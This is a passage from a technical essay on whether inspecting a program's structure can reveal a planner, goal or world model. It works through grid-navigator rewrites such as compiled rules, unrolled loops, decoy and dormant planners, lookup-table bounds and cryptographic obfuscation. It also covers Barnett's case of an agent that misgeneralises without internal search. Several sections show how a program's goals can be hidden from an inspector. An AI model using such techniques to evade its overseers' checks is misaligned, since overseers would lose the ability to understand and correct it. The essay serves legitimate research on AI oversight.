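4. The compiler turns the list into a circuit that outputs the action for the first condition that is true.

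The circuit always responds within a fixed time, and only the compiler manipulates goals. One of Kaelbling's examples is a robot with three goals in order of priority: don't crash, get a block into a certain room, and don't bother people. The robot normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, where the robot would hit a wall while getting into position, it asks a person to move the block instead. Kaelbling and Rosenschein add in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990) that the robot goes back to pushing as soon as the block is out of the corner. An observer would naturally say that the robot gives up its least important goal when it can't achieve all three, but while the robot runs, it only tests conditions in a fixed order.

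The same researchers also compiled away descriptions of the world, in an approach called situated automata. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a survey page from 1994, describes Ruler, their language for perception. A programmer might state that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that the ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The compiler then builds a circuit with an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. The machine contains no symbolic expressions, so a checker would find none of the programmer's statements about rain in it.

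An engineer can treat the grid navigator in the same way. Take the 3-by-3 grid with a wall in the centre, and fix the target in the north-east corner. The compiler can work backwards from the goal. It finds the cells from which one move reaches the target, then the cells from which one move reaches those, and so on. After four rounds, it has assigned a move to every open cell: "north" to four cells, "east" to three, and "stay" to the target. The four cells with "north" are exactly those with an open cell to the north, so the compiler can shorten the list to three rules:

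1. If the cell to the north is open, go north.
2. Otherwise, if the cell to the east is open, go east.
3. Otherwise, stay.

These rules give the same move as the plan lister in all eight open cells. They don't refer to a target, predict the result of a move or compare routes, so the program meets none of the four criteria. However, the rules are guaranteed to match the plan lister only for the eight inputs that the compiler worked from. If the wall moves from the centre to the cell west of the target, a robot following the rules from the south-west corner goes to the north-west corner and stays there, although it could still reach the target by another route.

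Kaelbling and Rosenschein show that a single Gapps rule can make the compiler do this kind of backward search, up to a chosen depth. In their example, a robot has to stack block a on block b and block b on block c within two moves. The compiler produces five condition-action pairs. In one, the action is to put a on b, and the conditions are that b is already on c, nothing is on top of a or b, and time has not run out. No pair covers arrangements that need more than two moves.

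Such a program is a version of what Schoppers (1987) called a universal plan in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. A classical planner receives a starting situation and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner receives only the goal, so it has to specify a reaction to each anticipated situation, and the environment determines which reactions the robot carries out. Schoppers's plans seem to keep more of the goal than Gapps circuits do. Schoppers's patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* (1995), describes a tree that defines actions and subplans for the goals and their subgoals, and a checker might well find a represented objective there. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* notes that universal plans are trivial to construct if either their running time or their size is unlimited, but Kaelbling considered Schoppers's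 plans too large for practical use.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein accept that a goal fixed in advance is only a specification, so it is "somewhat superfluous" to say that the robot has it. They give more weight to goals that change while the robot runs. But a program doesn't have to treat these as goals either. Write i for the robot's current information, g₀ for its fixed goals, and f′ for a routine that chooses actions based on a current goal and the information. If "extract" is the routine that works out the current goal, then

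$$f(i) = f'(\text{extract}(i, g_0),\ i)$$

defines a routine f that takes only information as input and always chooses the same action. For instance, a robot with the fixed goal of following orders can treat each order as one more thing that it perceives. The grid navigator's target is an input of this kind.

They also describe an interpreter for the same rules, which works through the goal again at every step instead of compiling it into a circuit. If the circuit and the interpreter break ties in the same way, they choose the same actions, but a checker would find a represented objective only in the interpreter. The result also depends on which version of the program the checker examines. Filan wanted a definition that engineers could apply to source code, and the goal is explicit in the Gapps source but not in the circuit that runs on the robot.

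The circuit could represent its goal in a less obvious way, through correlation, as Kaelbling and Rosenschein define representation. In their definition, a variable carries the information that p if p is true in every situation in which the variable has its present value. The variable has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies the top-level goal. This definition helps a designer who already knows the top-level goal, but it cannot help a checker find one, because any goal implies itself. Every variable in the machine therefore has whatever goal we name as the top-level goal.

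### Unrolling a loop

The distance spreader works in rounds. At first, the target has the number 0 and every other cell has infinity. In each round, every open cell c compares its own number with those of its open neighbours N(c), and takes

$$d_{k+1}(c) = \min\Big(d_k(c),\ 1 + \min_{c' \in N(c)} d_k(c')\Big).$$

A shortest path on a 4-by-4 grid has at most 15 steps, so 15 rounds are always enough. A programmer can replace the loop with 15 copies of the round. This gives a circuit with 15 layers of 16 cells, or 240 small updates, in which signals only travel forwards. If the numbers settle sooner, the remaining layers leave them unchanged, so the circuit gives the same moves as the loop on every 4-by-4 grid.

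Larger grids need more layers. On a 7-by-7 grid, walls can form a winding corridor of 31 cells. If the target is at one end and the robot at the other, no number gets near the robot in 15 rounds, so the program outputs "stay".

Machine learning researchers have built networks on this principle. *Value iteration*, a standard planning algorithm, repeatedly updates the value of each position using the values of the positions reachable from it. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) observes that one update on a grid amounts to passing the values through two standard neural network layers, a convolution layer and a max-pooling layer. Applying these layers K times performs K updates. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes the same computation as an unrolled network whose nodes are positions and whose connections are possible moves.

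Unrolling defeats a checker that recognises search by a loop that keeps generating candidates, but it is less effective against a more abstract version of the criterion. Suppose a programmer unrolls the plan lister for 4-by-4 grids instead. The resulting program has a separate copy of the tracing routine for each of 1,431,655,764 plans, followed by a part that selects the first success. It still contains the candidates and the selection, although it no longer produces the candidates one after another. Unrolling the distance spreader leaves the dispute over whether it searches unresolved.

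The unrolled distance spreader still has a represented objective, since each layer contains the distances calculated so far. An engineer can still replace the goal by assigning 0 to every open cell in the top row of the first layer. But the world model is less separable than in the loop version, where adding a secret passage between two cells means editing one rule about which cells are neighbours. In the unrolled circuit, the same change requires rewiring all 15 layers, so a criterion that requires the model to be in one place would exclude the circuit.

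*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of equivalence against theories that tie consciousness to feedback loops, because a network without feedback can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any network that has it.

### Mixing modelling with planning

Alex Flint, a commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, proposed a way to remove the boundary between a world model and a planner. Suppose an agent first works out what the world is like and then plans accordingly, and suppose it does both by gradient descent, which improves something through repeated small adjustments. Flint's alternative agent starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

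1. Sample N possible world models.
2. Score each model by the standard that the original agent used for choosing its model.
3. For each model, adjust the plan slightly to do better in that model, with larger adjustments for models that score higher.

The grid navigator sees the whole grid, so it doesn't have to infer the map. Suppose instead that a blurry camera leaves it with two possible maps. Only the northern route reaches the target on map A, and only the eastern route does on map B. Given the camera image, map A has a probability of 0.8 and map B has a probability of 0.2. A conventional agent would calculate these probabilities, store them, and go north.

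The alternative agent stores only its plan, which is a probability q of going north. Let q start at 0.5, and let ε be a small step size. Whenever the agent samples map A, it raises q by 0.8ε, and whenever it samples map B, it lowers q by 0.2ε. If it samples both maps equally often, the average change per sample is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2\varepsilon) = 0.3\varepsilon,$$

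so q rises until it is close to 1. The agent ends up going north too, but it never stores a verdict on which map is right.

Flint claimed, based on the convergence proofs for this type of gradient descent, that the agent should end up with the same plan as one that first calculates a probability for every world model. The first agent generally needs more computation to reach that plan. Someone who had only the machine code would never find a stored model of the agent's overall beliefs, and might struggle to tell which parts of the code model the world and which parts plan.

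Unlike the previous rewrites, this one preserves behaviour only in the limit. If the agent has to act when q is 0.9, it will go east one time in ten. Even in the limit, the two agents could end up with different plans if the problem has several plans that are each better than all similar ones, because gradient descent may settle on whichever is closest to where it started.

Another commenter, Q Home, asked how the agent could use models without having them. Flint answered that every neatly separated agent has a counterpart that isn't neatly separated and reaches the same plan in the limit, so the best agents don't have to be. Q Home then asked whether finding good models still requires modelling independent of planning, and whether the agent at least stores its current plan separately from the world models.

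These later questions have some force, because each sampled model exists for as long as the agent uses it, and the routine that scores models never refers to the plan. Pausing the program mid-round would reveal N models, each of which predicts the results of actions regardless of the goal. The world-model criterion therefore misses this agent only if it requires a single, lasting model. Flint suspected that modelling and planning could be entangled further, but didn't give a construction.

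The agent still has a represented objective, because it needs some measure of how well a plan does in each model, and an engineer could replace that measure. Whether the agent searches depends on whether repeatedly adjusting one plan counts as search.

Flint also thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of such an agent has to separate modelling from planning. Another of Flint's examples suggests why this may be true. Every day, a central computer sends out simple robots, then makes the next day's robots resemble the ones that collected the most of some resource. It is hard to say where this system has a world model or a planner. To improve faster, the computer could use video from the robots to learn to predict how well any robot policy would do, and then search for policies predicted to do well. This faster system has an obvious world model and search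 process.

### Running a search and ignoring it

The rewrites so far remove or disguise structure, but a programmer can also add structure that has no effect on behaviour. The decoy navigator runs the plan lister on its input, discards the answer, and outputs the move from its lookup table. On 3-by-3 grids, it makes the same moves as the plan lister. It takes as long to run as the plan lister and uses as much memory as the table.

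The self-referring program in the proof of Rice's theorem could contain the plan lister without ever running it. The decoy navigator does run it, so it meets even a criterion that requires the search to happen. A checker would also find a represented objective and a world model. Classifying the program as an agent fits its behaviour, since it does navigate like one, but is wrong about what produces that behaviour. If the programmer changes every row of the table to "stay", the classification is wrong about the behaviour too, because the program still plans a route at every step but never moves.

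This kind of mistake matters to engineers who want to predict what a system will do by reading its objective. The discarded search could be for a route to the south-west corner even if the robot's real target is elsewhere. An engineer who relied on that search would then predict the wrong destination.

An obvious fix is to require that the search affect the output. Engineers can test this by replacing the planner's answer with a different direction and checking whether the robot's move changes. The decoy navigator's move doesn't change, so its search correctly fails the revised criterion.

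But the repaired criterion misses other cases. A voting navigator, for example, runs the plan lister, the distance spreader and the lookup table, and outputs the move that at least two of them agree on. If an engineer changes any one of the three answers, the other two outvote it and the robot's move stays the same. The test would therefore find that none of the three programs affects the output, although together they fully determine it. The engineer would have to change two answers at once to see any effect. Engineers use similar redundancy in safety-critical systems to make them more reliable.

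The replaceable-goal criterion correctly excludes the simple decoy. If an engineer overwrites the planner's goal, the robot carries on as before, which shows that this goal wasn't guiding it. A programmer can defeat the criterion by adding a dormant planner. Suppose a navigator uses the three compiled rules as long as its stored goal is the north-east corner, and lists plans if the goal is anything else. When an engineer changes the goal, the robot competently pursues the new one, so the program passes the test even though it was only following the rules before the edit.

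### Harmful generalisation without a search

It can be dangerous for a structural criterion to miss an agent. Matthew Barnett's *malign generalization without internal search* (2020) gives the example of a "switch case" agent, which repeatedly identifies the state of the world and performs the actions stored for that state. The agent doesn't compare possible actions by how well they score on an objective.

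Barnett imagines training such an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. The real sign of a landing pad is a pair of flags, but every pad in training is also red. The agent might learn these rules:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the agent later encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, it will steer competently into the crater. A lander that searched for the thruster settings most likely to bring it to red ground could behave identically. The explicit-search criterion applies to that lander but not to Barnett's, although both would steer into the crater. This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often training produces such agents.

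Evan Hubinger doubted that Barnett's example would carry over to more capable systems, and thought that without optimisation a system's abilities probably wouldn't be robust enough to pose a serious risk. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives tic-tac-toe as a task that doesn't need optimisation, since simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Barnett had anticipated this kind of doubt by allowing the agent to call on powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines could search, but the harmful behaviour could still come from the outer rules that decide when to use them.

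That sounded to Hubinger like ordinary optimisation with an objective that depends on the situation. Barnett objected that we could describe anything this way. Suppose a person is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say that they maximise the probability of being a doctor if the coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, but it is simpler to say that they are following a conditional instruction. Barnett worried that a tool for inspecting AI systems might fail if it assumed that every system has one well-defined objective that guides a search.

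Hubinger thought a fixed set of conditions would be easy enough to interpret, and worried more about a system whose objective and optimisation keep changing each other. The result of applying a structural criterion depends largely on which part of the program the inspector examines. If Barnett's more capable agent runs a route finder, the agent meets the explicit-search criterion, but the inspector can't tell from the route finder's objective why the agent wanted to go to Paris.

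### How the criteria compare

In the table, a criterion "survives" a rewrite if it still gives the right verdict about what produces the program's behaviour.

| Rewrite | Where behaviour stays the same | Explicit search | Represented objective | Separable world model | Replaceable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabulation | On every input with a row | Miss | Miss | Miss | Survives for stored targets |
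| Compiling a fixed goal | In the situations compiled for | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Unrolling | Up to a chosen grid size | Survives unless it requires a loop | Survives | Survives unless the model must be in one place | Survives |
| Interleaving | In the limit | Survives if adjusting one plan counts | Survives | Survives unless it requires one lasting model | Survives |
| Decoy search | On every input with a row | False alarm unless the search must affect the output | False alarm | False alarm | Survives unless there is a dormant planner |

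Unrolling and interleaving defeat only narrow versions of the criteria, and a designer could fix those versions by describing the search or the model more abstractly. Tabulation and compiling are harder to deal with because they remove the structure altogether. The three compiled rules, for example, contain no planner, even under a better description of what a planner is.

Combining the criteria doesn't help much either. A checker that flags a program if it meets any one of the four still misses the compiled rules, and a checker that requires all four also misses the full lookup table. A programmer can also make the compiled rules meet all four criteria, without changing the program's moves, by adding a decoy search that takes over whenever someone edits the search's goal.

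## Whether limits on size and running time exclude the counterexamples

A lookup table can behave exactly like an agent without being built like one, but for most tasks it would be too large to exist. A structural criterion could therefore be required to give the right verdict only on programs that fit in a real computer's memory and answer in a reasonable time. These limits exclude large tables but leave most of the other counterexamples in place, and the time limit can exclude the planner too.

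### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers had a version of this argument about intelligence. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation by lookup. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might work out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way for the hour.

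Block says that this machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, yet has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, which would make intelligence an intensional property in this report's terms.

One objection is that the machine is physically impossible. Block starts with an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every logically possible machine, including those nobody could build. Storing the strings as a branching tree or limiting the vocabulary to 850 words would save memory, but Block concedes that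 these methods only delay the combinatorial explosion.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could converse before running out of storage. Speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations of t seconds, and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each. A machine that could store a bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, throughout a sphere billions of light years wide would run out of memory after 37 seconds of conversation. Most of that storage is too far away for its contents to arrive in time, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

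Shieber concludes that memorising machines don't threaten the Turing Test as a sufficient condition for intelligence. His argument shows that if a machine can chat for an hour, it isn't using a complete table, though this doesn't answer Block's claim about logical possibility. Engineers can therefore ignore such tables when classifying real programs, but the tables may still matter to philosophers trying to define agency.

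Block also considered a definition with a resource limit, under which a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing exponentially more resources. Block thinks this gives up the behavioural definition, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. A resource limit would have the same effect on a behavioural definition of agency. "Navigates well and fits in a gigabyte" is an intensional property, because the distance spreader can have it while a table with the same policy does not. A limit on a program's length is easy to check, but by Asperti's theorem it is undecidable in general whether a program's running time stays within a given growth rate, although an inspector can always impose a deadline.

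The limit also doesn't exclude every machine Block wanted to exclude. Block imagines a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in a person's body and types whatever the simulated fingers would type. Running for another hour only requires solving the same equations again, so the resources it needs don't grow rapidly. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, though its case is less clear than the table's.

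### The size of the navigator's table

The grid navigator's table becomes impossibly large almost as quickly. An n-by-n grid has n⁴ × 2^(n²) combinations of walls, position and target. About three quarters of these can't occur, for example because the robot would be inside a wall, but leaving them out hardly slows the table's growth.

| Grid | All combinations | Inputs that can occur |
|---|---|---|
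| 3-by-3 | 41,472 | 11,520 |
| 4-by-4 | 2²⁴, or about 17 million | 4.5 million |
| 5-by-5 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁹ |
| 10-by-10 | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 3.2 × 10³³ |

Neither the plan lister nor the distance spreader gets longer as the grid grows, so a limit on program size excludes only the table. A tight limit on running time excludes the plan lister, which is unwelcome because it is the only one of the three that everyone agrees is searching. If the robot has to cross an empty 10-by-10 grid from corner to corner, the plan lister tries almost 23 billion plans before it reaches any of the right length. If walls cut off the target, it tries about 5 × 10⁵⁹ plans before it gives up. The distance spreader numbers at most 100 cells in either case, so a tight limit on both size and time leaves only this program, whose status people dispute.

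### Harwood's bound

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood calculated how many correct answers a program must give before we can rule out that it is a lookup table. He assumed that we know the program's length.

A table of N input-output pairs has 2N cells. A programmer can shorten it by replacing each entry with a codeword and adding a routine that translates between the two. Suppose that entry i appears in nᵢ cells and has a codeword of lᵢ bits. The program has to be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, and the Kraft–McMillan inequality says that this is possible only if

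$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

The total length of the table is the sum of nᵢlᵢ. This is smallest when the inequality is an equality and the commonest entries have the shortest codewords, or more exactly when lᵢ = log₂(2N/nᵢ). The table therefore needs at least

$$\sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{2N}{n_i}$$

bits. If all the entries are different, every nᵢ is 1 and the bound is 2N log₂(2N).

Harwood's example is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of a string. Suppose a program of a million bits gives the right answer for 31,400 strings, and no string appears twice among the inputs and outputs. A table of these answers would need at least 62,800 × log₂ 62,800 bits, which is just over a million, even without the routines for searching and decoding, so the program is not a table. By the same calculation, a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters would have to give about 280 million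 correct answers to rule out a table.

The bound applies only to a pure table, which stores a representation of every input and every output. Commenters on Harwood's post pointed out that many programs combine calculation with lookup. For example, a program could divide its input by 10 and use the remainder to find the answer in a table with ten rows. Harwood doesn't count this as a lookup table, because each row serves many inputs and the division captures something real about the function. Another commenter suggested choosing the row with a hash function, which turns an input into a short number.

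By Harwood's formula, a table for the navigator on 3-by-3 grids needs at least 178,000 bits. But a programmer could store the outputs in a fixed order, with one slot for each of the 41,472 combinations, and calculate from the input which slot to read. There are only five different outputs, so each slot needs three bits and the whole array takes 124,416. The array is smaller than Harwood's bound because it doesn't store the inputs, yet most programmers would still call it a lookup table. Harwood agrees that the number of different outputs is what matters if we want to rule out tables anywhere in a program, and the navigator has five however large the grid is.

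Showing that a program isn't a table also doesn't show that it is an agent. It might not even compute the intended function, since it could fail on untested inputs. The three compiled rules from the previous section aren't a pure table, but they contain no planner. One commenter argued that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its lookup table, and that a program's choice of algorithm nearly always matters more than whether it is a table. Harwood accepted that there are many further distinctions to draw.

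### Levesque's addition books

Hector Levesque argued in 2009 that size limits can support a much stronger conclusion. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* describes a person who can't add, sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A gives the sum of every possible list, so the person only has to look it up. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. A book with 10²⁰ of the entries would be at the limit of what engineers could store and almost never contain the list that arrived.

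Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a 10-by-10 table of single-digit sums and explains how to work through the columns from right to left, carrying digits. Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even without knowing that the procedure is called addition. Other books in between have larger tables. One handles two columns at a time with a 100-by-100 table, and another uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Levesque counts these methods as addition too, in base 100 and base 10¹⁰.

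Levesque concludes from this that no physically possible book could produce the sums without teaching addition. Once the table is too large, a procedure has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces, and put the results together. Levesque counts any procedure that does this as addition, however strange it looks, provided it uses no outside help and extends to lists of any length. He compares this to the method Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962, which is still multiplication even though it works quite differently from the school method. It takes about n^1.58 steps for n-digit numbers, while the school method takes n².

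This seems right about addition, but only because the term is so broad. If we use "planning" as broadly, any compact program that finds shortest paths on grids of every size is planning, including the distance spreader. That would be a behavioural definition with a size limit, and an inspector couldn't use it to decide what to look for inside the program. Levesque's argument gives no reason to expect a compact pathfinding program to contain an explicit search, just as it gives no reason to expect a compact multiplication program to use the school method.

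### Ginsberg, Chapman and the fruitcake

Roboticists argued about size in 1989, after Schoppers and others had proposed working out a robot's reaction to every situation in advance. Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that most such plans would be too large to store, even as a circuit. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors, which can give any of 2ⁿ combinations of readings, and a circuit decides whether to act. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible policies. A circuit with g gates has to specify the type of each gate and where its two inputs come from, so there are at most

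$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+1}$$

circuits of that size. For there to be as many circuits as policies, g has to grow nearly as fast as 2ⁿ. With 20 sensors, most policies need about 31,000 gates or more. With 40 sensors, they need about 15 billion.

Ginsberg's example of a hard task was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", since nine blocks have more than 9! possible arrangements. David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the counting argument applies only to arbitrary functions. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because most functions of a million pixels also need enormous circuits. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can use.

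Chapman demonstrated this with a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of blocks. Its simple visual system can place and move a few markers on the scene, and a central circuit decides what to do next. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, finds another block with the same letter, removes anything on top of it, and puts it in place. Then it moves the first marker up one block and repeats. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and reports that Blockhead, whose central circuit has 152 gates, acts correctly in all of them.

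Those 152 gates don't include the visual system, which in Chapman's version read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had warned that a designer can hide the planning in the sensors, for instance with a sensor that means "take action 1 now". But Blockhead's visual system mostly performs general operations, such as moving a marker up by one block, so it is hard to see where any planning could be hidden. Chapman says Blockhead has no world model and doesn't need one, because most of what a model would contain is irrelevant to the next move.

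Ginsberg recognised that the counting argument is also a problem for planners, since a computer that runs a planner is a collection of gates. His hope that machines can plan depends on the world being fairly predictable, and Chapman relies on the same regularity to do without planning. The argument therefore can't show that compact programs have to plan. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) takes a middle position: storing reactions is an ordinary trade of memory for speed, and both extremes are undesirable.

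Most of the rewrites in the previous section would still be allowed if we limited programs to roughly the size and running time of the distance spreader on 10 by 10 grids.

| Rewrite | Does it fit within the limits? |
|---|---|
| Tabulation for every map and target | No, it needs 3.2 × 10³³ rows |
| Compiling one target on one map | Yes, with at most 100 pairs of positions and moves |
| Unrolling the distance spreader | Yes, with 99 layers of 100 cells |
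| Interleaving modelling and planning | Only if the plan settles down quickly enough |
| Decoy search | Yes, if the moves come from the distance spreader and the ignored search is short |

### Obfuscation as a theorem about definitions

We could accept that structural criteria classify some programs with the same behaviour differently, but still want a program's classification to survive any rewrite that keeps its function and makes it only moderately larger. A searcher, for example, should still count as a searcher after such a rewrite. A result from cryptography shows that, under plausible assumptions, no efficiently checkable criterion can meet this requirement if it separates equal-sized programs with the same function.

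The result concerns Boolean circuits, to which Rice's theorem doesn't apply. An indistinguishability obfuscator O is a randomised procedure that rewrites a circuit without changing its function, and makes it larger by at most a polynomial factor. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a full version of a paper from 2001, define it by the following condition. Let C₀ and C₁ be circuits of the same size k that compute the same function. Then for every efficient checker D,

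$$\big|\Pr[D(O(C_0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(O(C_1)) = 1]\big| \le \alpha(k),$$

where α(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. In other words, no efficient checker can tell which of the two circuits it has received in rewritten form.

For example, take two short-sighted navigators that output "stay" if the target is more than six steps away. One lists the 5,460 plans of up to six steps, and the other spreads distances for six rounds. They compute the same function, and we can add useless gates to the smaller circuit until they are the same size. Suppose a criterion D flags the plan lister and not the distance spreader. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that it flags their rewritten versions. It changes its verdict on the plan lister with probability 1 − p₀ and on the distance spreader with probability p₁. These add up to

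$$(1 - p_0) + p_1 = 1 - (p_0 - p_1) \ge 1 - \alpha(k),$$

so at least one of them is close to a half or higher. The criterion therefore fails to keep its verdict on at least one of the two navigators, although the rewrite changed neither's behaviour.

The program e in the proof of Rice's theorem had to contain the criterion it was a counterexample to. An obfuscator needs no information about the criterion, because the same method of rewriting works against every efficient criterion. But the obfuscation theorem describes what happens as circuits get larger, so it doesn't apply to a single small size such as 3-by-3 grids. It also covers only pairs of circuits of equal size, so a size limit can still exclude large tables.

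If the rewriting can take any amount of time, it requires no assumptions, because cryptography is needed only to make it efficient. Barak and colleagues note that O could list all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and return the first that computes the same function. Both navigators would then become the same circuit, so no criterion could distinguish them. Even a proof that P = NP, which would break most cryptography, wouldn't make the criterion work, because a program could then find that first circuit efficiently.

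Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed an efficient obfuscator whose security follows from four assumptions about problems that are hard to solve:

- **SXDH:** in certain pairs of algebraic groups, nobody can efficiently distinguish some related elements from random ones.
- **Learning with errors (LWE):** nobody can efficiently recover a secret from linear equations that each contain a small error.
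- **Learning parity with noise (LPN):** the same holds if most of the equations are exact but a few are completely wrong.
- **A simple pseudorandom generator:** some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

They assume that these problems are "subexponentially" hard, meaning roughly that an attack on a problem of size n takes at least 2^(n^ε) steps for some fixed ε > 0.

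In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be true takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, takes about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. This is less than 2^(cn) for large n, but it is still far more than 2^(n^ε) for any ε below 1, so it doesn't contradict assumptions of the kind that Jain and colleagues make. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, applies the same technique to some forms of LWE. Its attack is also only slightly faster than exponential, and the note disclaims any practical attack.

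A large quantum computer would be a more serious problem, because it could break SXDH. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several proposed obfuscators intended to withstand quantum attacks, but they rest on newer assumptions.

### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

Barak and colleagues also asked whether something like Rice's theorem holds for efficient checks of circuits. A direct translation fails because "outputs 0 when every input is 0" is a non-trivial extensional property that we can check by running the circuit once. But that check doesn't use the circuit's structure. They therefore conjectured that if an efficient checker can decide an extensional property by reading a circuit, another can decide it just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice. Researchers now call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.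 If it is true, and we can't efficiently check a behavioural definition of agency for all circuits by running them, then we can't do so by reading their code either.

Barak and colleagues left the conjecture open, but showed that a more general version is false if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The general version allows the checker to assume that the circuit belongs to a particular class. The counterexample uses the fact that someone with a program's code can give it to another program as input. Let a and b be long random strings. One program outputs b when given a, and 0 otherwise. A second program tests whether any program it is given turns a into b. Anyone with the first program's code can give it to the second and get the answer "yes". Someone who can only run the first program would have to guess a to distinguish it from a program that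 always outputs 0. Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into a single circuit. Any code equivalent to that circuit reveals a secret that running the circuit doesn't.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" shows that no obfuscator can hide everything except input-output behaviour for every program, and it suggests indistinguishability as a weaker goal. For agency, this means that an inspector who knows that a program belongs to a suitable class may learn facts about its behaviour from its code that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

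No one has proved the original conjecture or found a counterexample, but Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) found evidence for it in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*. They considered properties that can change when a function's output changes on any one of a great many inputs. "Makes the right move on every grid" is one such property, because a single mistake is enough to lose it. Testing can't settle such a property efficiently, since the tester might miss the one bad input. They showed that if an efficient checker could settle such a property from the circuit, there would be surprisingly small circuits for Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false if and only if Circuit-SAT is easy.

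The 2026 algorithm doesn't make Circuit-SAT easy in this sense. It works on formulas with short clauses, and the usual way of turning a circuit into such a formula adds a variable for every gate. The algorithm's running time then depends on the number of gates, which may be much larger than the number of inputs.

### What the hardness of planning shows

Perhaps tasks harder than grid navigation can only be solved by search. The navigator's task is easy because its input lists every cell. In most planning problems, the input describes the world by n facts that can each be true or false, and gives the conditions and effects of each action. There are up to 2ⁿ states, and even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Tom Bylander proved in the 1990s that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with polynomial memory and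 unlimited time.

If a program outputs the first move of a shortest plan, or "stay" if there is none, its output shows whether a plan exists. So if P differs from PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, no such program can run in polynomial time on every planning problem. A designer then can't replace a slow planner with a fast program that always makes the same moves, whatever its internal structure. Excluding a separate small circuit for each problem size requires the stronger assumption that polynomial-size circuits can't solve every problem in PSPACE.

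This result is about the worst case. Particular kinds of problem can be much easier, as Blockhead shows, and a useful robot can make mistakes or give up on the hardest problems. The result is also about functions, so it limits how fast a solver can be, but not how it works. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates the difference. One way to solve a formula with n variables is to try all 2ⁿ assignments of true and false. For large n, the new algorithm doesn't have time to do this, but it can still count exactly how many assignments make the formula true.

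A planner can also be slow without listing any plans. Let A be a matrix with a row and a column for every state, with a 1 where one move leads from the row's state to the column's, and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of Aᵏ give the number of k-step routes between each pair of states. The first power with a positive entry for the robot's position and the target gives the length of the shortest path. The program can then move to the first neighbour that is one step closer to the target. With n facts, the matrix has up to 2ⁿ rows, so this method takes exponential time, as we would expect from the hardness result. On the 3-by-3 grid with a wall in the centre, the entry for the robot's position and the target in A⁴ is 2 because there are two routes around the wall, but the program never lists either route.

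## Definitions that count how the program came to exist

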